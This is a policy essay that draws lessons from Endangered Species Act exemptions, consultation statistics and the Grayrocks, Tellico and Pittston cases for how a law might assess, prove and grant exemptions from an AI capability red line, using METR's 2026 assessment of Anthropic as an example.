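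Readers cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has merit, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to catch, whereas publishing a count of mussels does not help anyone destroy them. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

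Anthropic's position changed within about a week. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, in an amended share prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research direction. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence, had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

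Anthropic was right to count expected effects. A biological opinion is also a forecast, because a service that waited to observe jeopardy would report it too late to prevent it. Delay matters more for AI. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September, and models improve noticeably in seven weeks. However, a forecast gives its maker more room to choose the answer. Anthropic made its determination in a document that investors can sue over if it misleads them, which may have encouraged candour, but a company selling shares also gains from telling buyers how fast it is improving. A law should not depend on which of those motives is stronger.

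### Measurement, money and doubt

A drafter must choose who measures, who pays and which side bears the burden of proof. The developer could do the measuring, as could an outside body that it invites or a public agency with legal powers. METR is an example of the invited body, and its position is weak. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and smaller review, disclosed that the company had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just promised outside evaluators the same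 kind of access as employees and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

A binding red line needs the public agency, or assessors it appoints, to decide whether the line has been crossed, with a right to see internal data and test unreleased models. The developer can still run the tests and hand over the results, as the Corps of Engineers surveys its own riverbed. The developer should be free to submit written comments on the draft finding, which would go on file, but not to edit the draft. Trade secrets would justify redacting only the public version, so the agency and any exemption board would read the full text. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a further reason to publish as much evidence as possible. If an evaluator releases only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator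 from a friendly one, and companies will be free to choose the friendly one.

Donations fund METR, which takes no fee from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access and computing tokens (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But donors can stop giving, and a legal duty should not depend on their goodwill. If the developer hired and paid its assessor directly, the assessor would have a financial reason to please it. A levy on all large developers, which the agency collects and spends, would avoid both problems. It would not remove the social ties that Gyges stresses, such as friendships and shared offices between evaluators and company staff, so assessors would also need conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants.

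How a law handles doubt may matter most, as the Klamath review suggests. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law used the same baseline and set its threshold at exactly 2, the finding would depend entirely on which side had the burden of proof, because the interval includes values above and below 2.

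| Who must prove what | Figure that decides | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show clearly that the developer has crossed | Low end, 1.5 | Not crossed |
| Whichever is more likely | Central estimate, 1.9 | Not crossed, narrowly |
| The developer must show clearly that it has not crossed | High end, 2.8 | Crossed |

Even that interval understates the doubt, because other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

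American courts have not settled whether doubt should count in a species' favor. In 1979 Congress softened Section 7, requiring agencies to show that jeopardy is not *likely* rather than that it will not happen, but the negotiators wrote in their report that the species should still have the benefit of the doubt. The services followed that instruction for decades. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling for lobster fishermen in a case about right whales, held that the marine service could not rely on worst-case assumptions, because the instruction was in the report and not in the Act. Anyone drafting an AI red line who wants doubt to count against the developer would need to say so in the statute.

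For irreversible harms, such as the release of a model's weights, it is better to treat the line as crossed when the evidence is in doubt. The developer can reduce the doubt by sharing its evidence, and if it withholds data that the assessor has asked for, the assessor should treat the line as crossed. Some harmless systems will be prohibited as a result, and their makers will apply for exemptions that they should not need. The law should let them reopen the finding with new test results first, so that the exemption board hears only from developers whose systems cross the line.

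## How often exemptions were sought, and why so seldom

The Congressional Research Service counted six attempts to obtain an exemption between 1978 and 2017, and the 2026 exemption for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico brings the total to seven.

| Case | Who started it | Species at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee, 1978–79 | Congress | Snail darter | The Committee refused unanimously |
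| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming, 1978–79 | Congress | Whooping crane | The Committee agreed unanimously, with conditions |
| Pittston oil refinery, Maine, 1979 | The company | Bald eagle and whales | The company gave up after a court ruling |
| Consolidated Grain and Barge dock, Illinois, 1985–86 | The company, with the landowner's money | Orange-footed pearly mussel | The applicant withdrew before the hearing |
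| Suwannee River Authority dredging, Florida, 1986 | The authority's consulting engineer | Manatee | The authority's board withdrew |
| Oregon timber sales, 1991–92 | The Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency | Northern spotted owl | The Committee exempted 13 of 44 sales |
| Gulf of Mexico oil and gas, 2026 | Nobody applied; the Defense Secretary made a security finding | Whales, among others | The Committee granted the exemption |

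Congress itself sent the two dams to the Committee in the 1978 amendments. The opposing parties at Grayrocks had already settled when the Committee met, and it largely confirmed their settlement. Applicants dropped the next three cases before any hearing. So in 48 years only one ordinary application, for the Oregon timber sales, has reached a vote, and the Bureau later cancelled the sales that the Committee had exempted. The Act also allows the President to make the necessary findings alone when a public facility needs rebuilding after a disaster. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) reports that no President has done so.

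### Measured against consultations

The number of exemptions means little without the number of projects that might have needed one. The best-known figure comes from *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015), which examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. It found no project that the Service had stopped or extensively altered because of a finding of jeopardy or of damage to critical habitat. The Service also usually finished consultations well within the legal time limit.

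The Service found jeopardy only twice in those seven years, according to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*. In one case, it concluded that a Forest Service plan to use fire retardant on national forests would jeopardise 45 species or damage their habitat. A court rejected that decision in 2011, and a new consultation found no jeopardy. The other case concerned the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, and the project went ahead with minor concessions.

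California's irrigators would dispute that those concessions were minor. The restrictions that followed the smelt finding limited how much water the state and federal pumps could take, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some farms received none in some years, although drought and state water rules also contributed. A published reply to the study, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, welcomed the attempt to collect data but argued that the data gave no information about economic impact. The Pacific Legal Foundation similarly objected that the Act still burdens private landowners and makes public water projects more expensive. Both objections are fair, because Malcom and Li showed that the Service hardly ever blocks a project but did not show that compliance is cheap.

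Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, an environmental advocacy group, and disclosed this in the paper. Clark (2016), who led the group at the time, compared their figure with two older counts. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, did the same analysis for the National Marine Fisheries Service.

| Service and period | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Rate | Projects blocked or cancelled |
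|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | 10,762 | 173 | 1 in 62 | 2 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | 350 | 1 in 210 | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 2 | 1 in 44,145 | 0 |
| Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 72 | 1 in 346 | 0 |

These four counts cover 197,505 consultations and 597 jeopardy findings, and they leave out many years. Applicants have filed four ordinary applications since the exemption process began, which is fewer than one for every 49,000 consultations and fewer than one for every 149 jeopardy findings.

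Exemption applications are best compared with the number of projects that could not go ahead. The Fish and Wildlife Service's findings ended 20 projects in the two older periods, when applicants also filed two of the four applications, Pittston's and the Oregon one. That is roughly one application for every ten blocked projects, although the sources do not match applications to individual blocked projects. Applications were rare mostly because consultation resolves nearly every conflict before anyone needs an exemption, but that does not explain why most of the parties who lost their projects never asked for one.

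Newer official figures are larger because they include more than consultations. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Consultations with Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that the Service helped agencies with Section 7 nearly 147,000 times in the 2024 fiscal year. Its website handled more than 142,000 of these, and the vast majority of the total were requests for a list of local species, technical advice or informal consultations. The Service's *Review of the ESA Interagency Section 7 Consultation Process* (2023), a report to Congress, is a better guide to the yearly workload. It gives an average of about 1,000 formal and 11,000 informal consultations a year. Dividing the number of exemptions by 147,000 instead of 12,000 would make them look about twelve times rarer.

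### Good planning or weak enforcement

The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in one in 62 consultations around 1980 and one in 44,145 after 2008. Better planning may explain some of the drop. The Service says many projects would have harmed listed species as first planned, but that agencies changed the designs during informal consultation. Projects changed at that stage don't appear in the statistics as conflicts.

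The less flattering explanation is that the Service stopped making difficult findings. Clark asked whether it lacked the money and staff to do more than glance at projects, or was discouraging its biologists from issuing controversial jeopardy opinions. Li wrote in Defenders of Wildlife's *New analysis dispels myths about the Endangered Species Act* (2015) that the Service had "virtually ceased" finding that projects threatened a species' survival. He thought better planning, better negotiation and laxer enforcement had probably all contributed.

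There is some direct evidence of lax review. *Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) scored more than 120 consultations about sea turtles in Florida against the two services' own handbook. The Army Corps of Engineers had proposed all the projects, and both services review sea turtles, so the consultations were closely comparable. The marine service's documents were 1.4 times as likely to score higher for completeness. In some informal cases, the Fish and Wildlife Service's South Florida office had put a sticker of consent on the Corps's letter without any analysis. Both services commonly ignored the harm they had authorised in earlier consultations. *Restoring the Emergency Room*, a 2022 law review article, describes the result as a "steady drumbeat of adverse impacts" that gradually pushes species closer to extinction.

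Staffing fits this explanation too. The Service reports that its environmental review staff shrank by 20 per cent between 2003 and 2022, while the number of listed species grew by 39 per cent. But jeopardy findings had begun to fall before 2003. A speaker told a U.S. Senate hearing that the Service's Pacific region completed 14,004 consultations in 2001 and found jeopardy in three. The speaker was complaining that biologists spent too much time on thousands of projects with negligible effects. That complaint is compatible with the sticker, because an office that must answer every request will answer many of them carelessly.

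The marine service's rate of jeopardy findings stayed level from 2000 to 2017, at more than a hundred times the Fish and Wildlife Service's rate after 2008. Some of that gap must come from differences between the species, because salmon and steelhead migrate through rivers that thousands of projects affect. Still, it is hard to believe that planning improved so much more on land than in water, when the Corps of Engineers consults the marine service far more often than any other agency does.

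Evans and colleagues also found evidence for keeping the expert reviewer. The agency proposing the action and the marine service agreed about its effects 79 per cent of the time, and in 71 per cent of disagreements the agency had underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, the agency had concluded that its action would not harm a species, but the marine service found jeopardy. If agencies had reviewed themselves, those 22 conflicts would not have been recorded, and nobody would have thought to seek an exemption.

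### Who may apply, and how long it takes

Only the agency, the state's governor, or a company refused a permit because of Section 7 can apply for an exemption, so trade associations and towns that want the jobs cannot. The applicant must wait until consultation ends in a finding of jeopardy or damage to critical habitat, and must explain why it cannot change the project to comply.

The invented river project shows how the deadlines add up. Suppose the Fish and Wildlife Service issues its opinion on 1 March, finding that no version of the dredging would spare the mussels. The Corps of Engineers has 90 days, until 30 May, to apply for an exemption. The Interior Secretary then has 20 days, until 19 June, to decide whether the Corps consulted in good faith, carried out any biological assessment the law required, and avoided spending that would rule out alternatives. If the Corps fails on any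 of these, the application ends. Otherwise, the Secretary has 140 days, until 6 November, to hold a formal hearing and write a report. An administrative law judge runs the hearing and can demand documents and testimony. The Committee then has 30 days, until 6 December, to vote.

The deadlines for an exemption add up to 280 days, on top of up to 135 for the consultation. The three stages after filing should take no more than 190 days, but the Oregon application took 232 from filing to vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology. An applicant can save most of the first 90 days by filing promptly but has little control over the rest.

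### Three applications that came to nothing

The Pittston Company wanted to build an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that the refinery would jeopardise bald eagles, and the National Marine Fisheries Service found that it would endanger whales. The Environmental Protection Agency then refused Pittston a permit to discharge waste water. In 1979 Pittston appealed and applied for an exemption at the same time, because the right to apply for an exemption lapsed after 90 days. The parties suspended the exemption process to look for a compromise but did not find one.

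Environmental groups asked a court to stop the application, arguing that it was premature while the appeal was undecided. The Justice Department conceded that the law was unclear. In 1980 the court agreed with the groups, reasoning that it made no sense to start the exemption process before anyone knew whether an exemption was necessary. Jon Goldstein, a former Interior Department official, later recalled that the issue disappeared "because Pittston gave up". Congress amended the law in 1982, so that a company can now apply only after the agency has formally refused the permit, and cannot pursue an appeal and an exemption at the same time.

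The Consolidated Grain and Barge Company wanted a barge docking area on the Ohio River at Mound City, Illinois, where the orange-footed pearly mussel lived. The Corps of Engineers refused the permit after the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the project was likely to jeopardize the mussel. The landowner agreed to pay for an exemption application, but the company would not commit similar funds. By December 1985 the Interior Secretary had accepted that the application met the threshold conditions and had set a hearing for 28 January in St Louis. The official notice stated that the company carried the burden of proof and listed 15 questions for it to answer.

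The administrative law judge held a preliminary conference on 8 January, but the company sent nobody. A partner of the landowner's lawyer came without a witness list, knew little about the case, and asked for another week. The applicant withdrew before the hearing.

The Florida application may never have been valid, because it is unclear whether the Suwannee River Authority had authorized the consulting engineer who filed it. He applied on the authority's behalf on 30 July 1986 for permission to dredge Alligator Pass, a channel through manatee habitat, after the Corps had refused a permit. Two weeks later the authority's board declined to endorse the application and asked to withdraw it. The engineer then wrote on his own stationery asking for it to continue, and after several contradictory letters the withdrawal stood.

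All three failed before anyone weighed their merits. Pittston failed because of a badly drafted deadline, and the other two because no applicant was willing to make the case. An AI law can avoid Pittston's problem by starting the time limit for an exemption only after every appeal against the finding has ended. It should also require the developer's chief executive to sign the application and its board to approve it. The questions put to Consolidated Grain are worth copying and publishing in advance, because that will discourage applicants who cannot answer them.

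### Why so few apply

Cost deters some applicants, because whoever wins an exemption must pay for the mitigation measures for as long as the project operates, which for a dam could mean forever. The effects on other people also matter, particularly to a governor. An exemption covers one project and does not release the wildlife services from their duty to save the species, so the services may treat every other project in the species' remaining habitat more strictly.

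An exemption may also achieve little, because it lifts only the Endangered Species Act's restrictions, and the project may still break a water law or a state law. At the Californian pumps, state limits on water quality often restrict pumping before the species rules do. Few politicians or companies want to argue in public for a step that might cause an extinction, especially if the gain is modest.

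A large conflict can also bypass the Committee, as one did in California. In 2009, during a third year of drought, some water users and their allies campaigned for the governor and the President to start the exemption process over the smelt and salmon restrictions. The agencies that run the pumps, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the state's water department, did not seek an exemption. Members of Congress worked on bills instead, and in December 2016 a water infrastructure act allowed extra pumping under certain conditions. A low number of exemptions therefore does not prove that a prohibition is holding, because its opponents may have turned to the legislature.

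President Trump tested whether easier access to the Committee would produce more applications. His order of 20 January 2025, which declared a national energy emergency, told the Interior Secretary to convene the Committee at least once a quarter to consider applications. If there were none, its members or their delegates were to identify ways the species law obstructed energy projects. On 30 March 2026, Kranz reported that the Committee had not convened for more than 30 years and that no application was pending for the Gulf. The exemption granted the next day rested on a security finding, so the order had still not led to an application that anyone had to justify.

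One reason may be that the same order told agencies to make the fullest lawful use of the emergency consultation rules. Those rules let an agency act first and complete formal consultation afterwards, so it has little reason to spend 280 days proving a case in public. But the order also suggests that the Committee's failure to meet regularly was never the main obstacle. An AI exemption board can be available without regular meetings, and scheduling them might lead it to seek out cases.

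### The ordinary route for an AI developer

No regulator has yet run an exemption process for an AI red line, so this is inference, but Section 7 suggests that drafters should put more effort into the ordinary route to compliance than into the exemption. If a developer can learn early that a planned model would cross the line, and can get a changed plan approved, it will seldom need an exemption.

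The route should begin before a large training run, with the developer completing an online form that describes the computing power, training data and intended uses. The Fish and Wildlife Service's website already offers something similar for small projects. The organiser of a firework display or boat race near Florida's manatees can answer questions and receive an automated response. Most AI projects, such as a model that reads invoices, could get clearance the same day, leaving assessors free for the difficult ones.

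A developer whose plan did not pass would talk to the assessors informally. If both sides agreed in writing that the model would stay below the capability threshold, training could start, with tests at agreed points. Otherwise, the assessors would have perhaps 45 days to complete a formal assessment, and would publish their opinion. If they found that the model would cross the threshold, they would have to offer a changed plan that kept the developer's purpose, if one existed.

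Suppose the red line forbids training a system that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A company plans a general science model that will cost $400 million. Novices using its previous model complete 35 of the 100 steps in a harmless substitute procedure. The threshold is 60, and the assessors expect novices using the new model to complete 75. They propose that the company leave out the half per cent of its training data that deals with handling and altering viruses, repeat the test when training is a quarter and half done, and stop if the score passes 50. The company accepts. The changes cost $12 million and take three weeks, and the company still gets a model that is good at chemistry, physics and most of biology.

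Another company wants to build a system that designs defences against engineered pathogens, which requires the system to understand how people make them. The company could not change its plan to comply, because the product depends on the forbidden ability. It would have to drop the project or apply for an exemption, and exemptions should exist for applicants like this.

The species law also allows one review to cover many similar projects. In 2017 the Fish and Wildlife Service completed a single consultation on culvert replacements and other stream crossing repairs in Maine that affect Atlantic salmon, so road builders no longer need a full review for each repair. An AI assessor could likewise approve a model together with a defined range of later adjustments, such as retraining it for customer service in another language. The range would have to exclude any adjustment that might restore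 the forbidden ability.

The comparison is weaker here because the alternatives for AI are less reliable. If the Corps dredges seven miles and leaves the eighth alone, the mussels in the eighth are fairly safe. Nobody can be as confident about a model trained without half a per cent of its data, because it may infer what is missing from ordinary biology, or a customer may retrain it on the missing papers. The assessors would therefore have to test the finished model as well as approve the plan, and some developers would discover only then that the alternative had failed. For that reason alone, exemption requests would be more common than under the species law.

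Exemption applications would also be more common for AI because of the kind of project under review. Many of the consultations behind the reassuringly low species figures concern routine work, such as docks and bank repairs, whereas a regulator of advanced AI might review 30 large training runs a year, nearly all by wealthy companies working close to the threshold. The drafter should therefore estimate applications from the number of refusals, as with the 20 blocked projects, rather than the number of reviews. If the regulator refused ten models in a year, one application would match the older species figures, but three or four would not be surprising because a finished model is worth so much.

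The legislature should worry as much about a year with no refusals as about a year with many. To distinguish good planning from careless approval, the regulator should publish how many plans it reviewed, how many it changed and what it changed. Each year, a separate team should also retest a random sample of the approved models after release, without seeing the original opinions. If that team finds that assessors cleared models that cross the red line, the small number of exemption requests suggests that developers did not need to ask.

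## What an applicant must prove, and on what conditions

An applicant whose case reaches the Endangered Species Committee has to prove it. Under the Act, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* reproduces, at least five members voting in person must make four findings:

- The project has no reasonable and prudent alternative.
- Its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest.
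- It is of regional or national significance.
- Neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that closes off alternatives.

If five members make these findings and set mitigation measures, the Committee must grant the exemption. Members can still refuse by declining to make the findings, and phrases such as "clearly outweigh" give them wide discretion to do so. An AI law with more precise tests should say that the board *may* grant an exemption, because no drafter can foresee every good reason for refusing one.

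The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 452—Consideration of Application by the Secretary* (1985) allows opponents to join the case at the hearing and cross-examine witnesses.

### Comparing a project with its best alternative

A reasonable and prudent alternative is another way of doing the same project, but the finding on benefits also requires a comparison with different projects. In the invented river case, suppose that no version of the dredging would spare the mussels and the Corps of Engineers applies for an exemption. Deepening the channel would be worth $100 million to the region after costs, while extending a railway to the grain terminals would be worth $90 million and leave the mussels alone. The dredging would add only $10 million to what the region could gain from the railway, though the Corps would like the Committee to weigh the full $100 million against the loss of a species.

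| What the Committee compares the dredging with | What the dredging adds | The exemption is justified only if the mussel's survival is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, worth $0 | $100 million | Clearly less than $100 million |
| Smaller barges in the dry season, worth $40 million | $60 million | Clearly less than $60 million |
| The railway, worth $90 million | $10 million | Clearly less than $10 million |

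The mussel counts in this comparison because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 450—General Provisions* defines benefits, tangible or intangible, to include environmental and cultural ones. Members need not put a price on the mussel, but they must judge whether $10 million is clearly worth more. The regulation also counts doing nothing as an alternative, along with options outside the project's objectives and the agency's jurisdiction, so the Corps cannot dismiss the railway on the ground that it does not build railways.

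The regulation is badly worded because it defines these other courses of action as "reasonable and prudent alternatives", and the Committee must already have found that there are none. The sensible reading is that the first finding covers changes to the project and the second covers everything else that might serve the public. An AI law should define the scope of each finding explicitly.

This comparison led the Committee to refuse an exemption for the Tellico dam, because its staff found the dam about as valuable as a plan to develop the free-flowing river. For the Gulf of Mexico in 2026, Legal Planet's *The "God Squad" is Subject to a Lot of Limits* pointed out that one obvious alternative was for the oil industry to obey the limited restrictions already in force. Compared with that alternative, the benefit of an exemption is avoiding the cost of the restrictions, not the value of the oil.

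The company that wants to build a system for designing defences against engineered pathogens would probably claim the value of preventing every outbreak the system might stop, perhaps $5 billion. But if a government laboratory could run the same system for approved researchers and secure $4.6 billion of that, the board would weigh only the remaining $400 million against the danger of a general release. Waiting is also an alternative. If a safer system is likely to do the same work in a year, the exemption provides only one year's benefit.

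Applicants will leave out the alternatives that weaken their case. Under the species law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 451—Application Procedure* (1985) requires an applicant to explain why its project is clearly better than "each considered alternative", which gives the applicant a reason to consider only a few. The Interior Secretary's report and the hearing can add others. For AI, the assessors who found that the model crosses the red line should list the alternatives, because they have already looked for a changed plan that would comply.

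### Significance and treaties

Congress did not require the two dams of 1979 to prove regional or national significance, so the Committee first applied that test to the Oregon timber sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan proposed rejecting 31 of the 44 sales because eleven had reasonable and prudent alternatives, twelve lay in critical habitat or in areas that the owl's recovery plan set aside, and eight were not regionally significant. If the Committee had judged the sales as one programme, it could have exempted some that did not qualify on their own. An AI board should likewise judge each model and each use separately.

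Significance would be a poor test for AI exemptions. A timber sale may matter only to its county, but any company that can afford to train a leading model can argue that it matters to the nation. Drafters could instead require a named public need, such as a vaccine for a specified disease, and state that revenue and market position do not count.

The Secretary of State can also end an application by certifying that the exemption would break a treaty. The certificate is due within 60 days of the application, well before the Interior Secretary's report describes the project in full. If governments agree on an AI treaty, national exemption processes should include this check, with a deadline after the evidence has been gathered.

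### Money already spent

Congress added the rule on prior commitments because the Tennessee Valley Authority had kept building the Tellico Dam. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act and Habitat Conservation Plans* quotes a court's view that the rule exists to stop agencies "steam rolling" their projects to completion. The rule also applies to private permit applicants. The Interior Secretary checks compliance first, and the Committee checks it again before voting.

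The rule covers only the period after consultation begins, and it forbids only commitments that close off an alternative. In the original river case, the Corps could pay for surveys and engineering drawings during consultation, but it could not dump gravel in the side channel that barges could use to get past mile five.

Economists usually advise ignoring money already spent and comparing only future costs and benefits. This is sound for a single decision, but it rewards an applicant that spends first. For example, the general science model would cost $400 million, or $412 million under the assessors' changed plan. Suppose its benefits would be $700 million under the original plan and $690 million under the changed one.

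| When the board compares them | Original model | Changed plan | Advantage of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 − 400 = $300 million | 690 − 412 = $278 million | $22 million |
| After the company has trained the original | $700 million, with nothing left to pay | $278 million | $422 million |

The company has made its case for an exemption look nineteen times stronger by spending the money, although neither the danger nor the alternative has changed.

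The species-law rule would not cover this case, because training a model does not close off the alternatives. The company can still lock the model away, or delete it and train another. An AI law needs a stricter rule. A developer that trained without clearance, or departed from the approved plan, should be unable to apply for an exemption to release the model. A developer that followed the plan but got unexpected test results should be able to apply, but the board should use the figures from before training, so it can weigh at most $22 million.

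This will sometimes waste a good model, and the public will share the loss. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the developer can often keep most of the value by letting a few supervised users work with the finished model. The law should also treat some acts as forbidden commitments in themselves, such as publishing the weights, giving copies to a partner, or signing contracts that promise delivery by a set date.

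### Grayrocks

The Grayrocks Dam is the best example of an exemption with conditions. In the 1970s a group of public power companies, led by the Basin Electric Power Cooperative, began building a $1.6 billion coal-fired plant near Wheatland, Wyoming, to supply customers in eight states. The dam would hold back the Laramie River to cool the plant. The Laramie flows into the Platte, and 275 miles downstream, in Nebraska, about 75 of the roughly 100 whooping cranes left in the wild stopped to rest and feed during migration. They roosted on open sandbars and in shallow water, which plants would invade if the river ran too low.

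The Army Corps of Engineers, whose permit the dam needed, consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service in October 1977, after some prompting. Two months later the Service replied that the project could jeopardise the cranes' habitat and that it needed about three years to study it. The Corps thought this unreasonable and issued the permit in March 1978 (Harrington 1980, *Endangered Species Protection and Water Resource Development*). Nebraska and two environmental groups sued. When the court heard the case in August, the companies had built about half the project. In October the judge set aside the permit and a federal loan guarantee and ordered the companies to stop construction, though an appeals court suspended that order.

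With the cranes, the Service and the new Committee all standing between them and a finished plant, the companies settled on 4 December 1978. They agreed to:

- use no more than 23,250 acre-feet of water a year at the plant (about 29 million cubic metres)
- release set minimum flows from the reservoir at different times of year
- replace, with some adjustments, water that a nearby irrigation district withdrew
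- pay $7.5 million into a permanent trust fund for the cranes' habitat
- lobby the Wyoming legislature to make transfers of water rights more difficult.

In return, the plaintiffs dropped their objections to the permit and the loan guarantee. The deal would take effect only if the Committee cleared the project.

Four days later the Service issued its biological opinion, and the planned three-year study was no longer an obstacle. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Whooping Cranes and the Grayrocks Dam Can Coexist, Interior Agency Says* (1978), the project would probably harm the habitat, but the companies could offset this by replacing all the water the plant used or by paying for a trust fund large enough to improve the habitat or buy more.

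On 23 January 1979, after considering four other alternatives, the Committee voted unanimously to exempt the dam. The Secretary of Agriculture proposed the motion and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency seconded it. The order adopted the settlement's terms as conditions and required the power project to pay for them. The Department of the Interior explained that these duties applied regardless of what happened to the settlement, so the parties could not later agree to drop them.

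The conditions varied in strength. Harrington simulated the project as originally planned, using river records from 1927 to 1978, and estimated that it would have cut the Platte's flow at Overton, Nebraska, by an average of 2.5 per cent. The power plant accounted for only about 14,000 of the 45,000 acre-feet lost in an average year, and a linked irrigation scheme for about half. The cap of 23,250 acre-feet was therefore well above the plant's expected use and would probably have limited it only in exceptional years. The guaranteed releases and the fund did more for the cranes. The fund still exists as the Crane Trust, which protects nearly 10,000 acres, according to its *Ensuring a Future for North America's Cranes*. Three trustees run it, one for each participant in the settlement.

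Grayrocks provides little evidence of how the findings work in a contested case. If the settlement avoided jeopardy, as the Service believed, the project had a reasonable and prudent alternative and needed no exemption. The Committee considered the project because Congress had ordered it to. Many people praised the settlement as proof that environmental disputes could end in compromise, but Harrington warned against treating the dispute as a simple contest between conservation and development. He counted at least six interests, and the result depended on an uneasy alliance between environmentalists and Nebraskans who wanted the water for their own development. The cranes benefited from having allies with money at stake. The public that an AI red line protects may have no such allies, so the law should let any affected person go to court to enforce an exemption's conditions.

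### Who pays, and for how long

An applicant, even a federal agency or a state governor, must carry out and pay for mitigation measures. These can include breeding the species in captivity, moving it elsewhere, and buying or improving habitat. The applicant must have the measures authorised before the project goes ahead, fund them at the same pace as the rest of the work, and report publicly every year until they are complete. The 2026 Gulf exemption added no new measures.

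The Act favours applicants by counting the cost of mitigation towards a project's total budget but not towards its ratio of benefits to costs. A dam with benefits of $110 million and building costs of $100 million has a ratio of 1.1. If saving the species costs another $20 million, the true ratio falls to about 0.92, but the official ratio stays at 1.1. An AI board should count the cost of every safeguard it orders, because otherwise it could approve a model whose total costs exceed its benefits.

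Grayrocks is a useful model for AI conditions because the companies paid a fixed sum into a fund they did not control. The company designing defences against pathogens might pay $60 million into a trust that checks orders for synthetic DNA and monitors sewage for new diseases. The trust would keep the money even if the company later went bankrupt or changed its mind about safety. The company should also pay for security at its own laboratory and for an outside inspector, but those duties are easier to neglect because they depend on its continued cooperation.

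Exemptions under the species law are permanent in principle, provided that someone carried out a biological assessment of the project first. They cover every listed species, including any that the assessment missed. An exemption can lose its permanence only if the Secretary finds that it would cause the extinction of a species that nobody considered, and the Committee decides within 60 days of that finding that the exemption should not be permanent. In the meantime, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Committee review and final determinations* requires the holder to refrain from anything that would cause the extinction. This provision does not apply if a species that the Committee did consider turns out to be in far greater danger than it thought.

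A permanent exemption makes some sense for a dam, since nobody would build one on a licence that might lapse in two years, but it makes much less sense for an AI model that its developer will soon replace. An AI exemption should cover one version of the model, one purpose and one group of users, and it should expire after perhaps twelve months unless the developer proves its case again. The board should be able to suspend it at once if new tests show that the danger is greater than the assessors believed. A developer that finds twelve months too short to recover its costs can say so in its application, and the board can treat that as evidence of how far the exemption's purpose is commercial.

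### Europe's habitats rule

The European Union has a similar exemption in Article 6(4) of its 1992 Habitats Directive, which protects a network of important natural sites called Natura 2000. A government may approve a project that would damage one of these sites if there is no alternative solution and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. It must then take all the compensatory measures needed to keep the network as a whole intact, and tell the European Commission about them.

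Sites with the most endangered habitats or species have extra protection. There the government may rely only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless it first obtains the Commission's non-binding opinion on another reason.

This rule differs from the American one in two ways that matter for a drafter. The government that makes the decision wants the project, or at least answers to the people who want it, but its duty to compensate is stricter. The Committee need only order reasonable steps to minimise the harm, while a European government must make up for the loss, apparently at any cost.

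Governments use the European exemption much more often than the American one. McGillivray (2012), in *Compensating Biodiversity Loss*, counted 15 published Commission opinions up to July 2011, with two more soon afterwards. Governments notified 21 projects to the Commission between 2007 and 2010, when it published three opinions. Britain alone judged compensation necessary in 16 cases between 2001 and 2006, without asking for an opinion in any of them. Much of the difference from the United States arises because damage to one protected site, which triggers the European process, is far more common than a threat to a whole species, which triggers the American one.

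McGillivray approved of the compensation duty but thought the Commission applied it badly. He judged its opinions on whether the replacement habitat would work like the original, whether developers' interests biased the design, whether anyone could monitor and enforce the measures, and how much economic pressure shaped them. The opinions did poorly on all four counts, and a lack of transparency was common to these problems. He assessed the process and did not try to measure whether the new habitats succeeded, which can take many years to find out. The Commission itself complained that governments' assessments of damage were "frequently vague and too general". A vague assessment may miss the damage altogether, so that nobody has to compensate for it.

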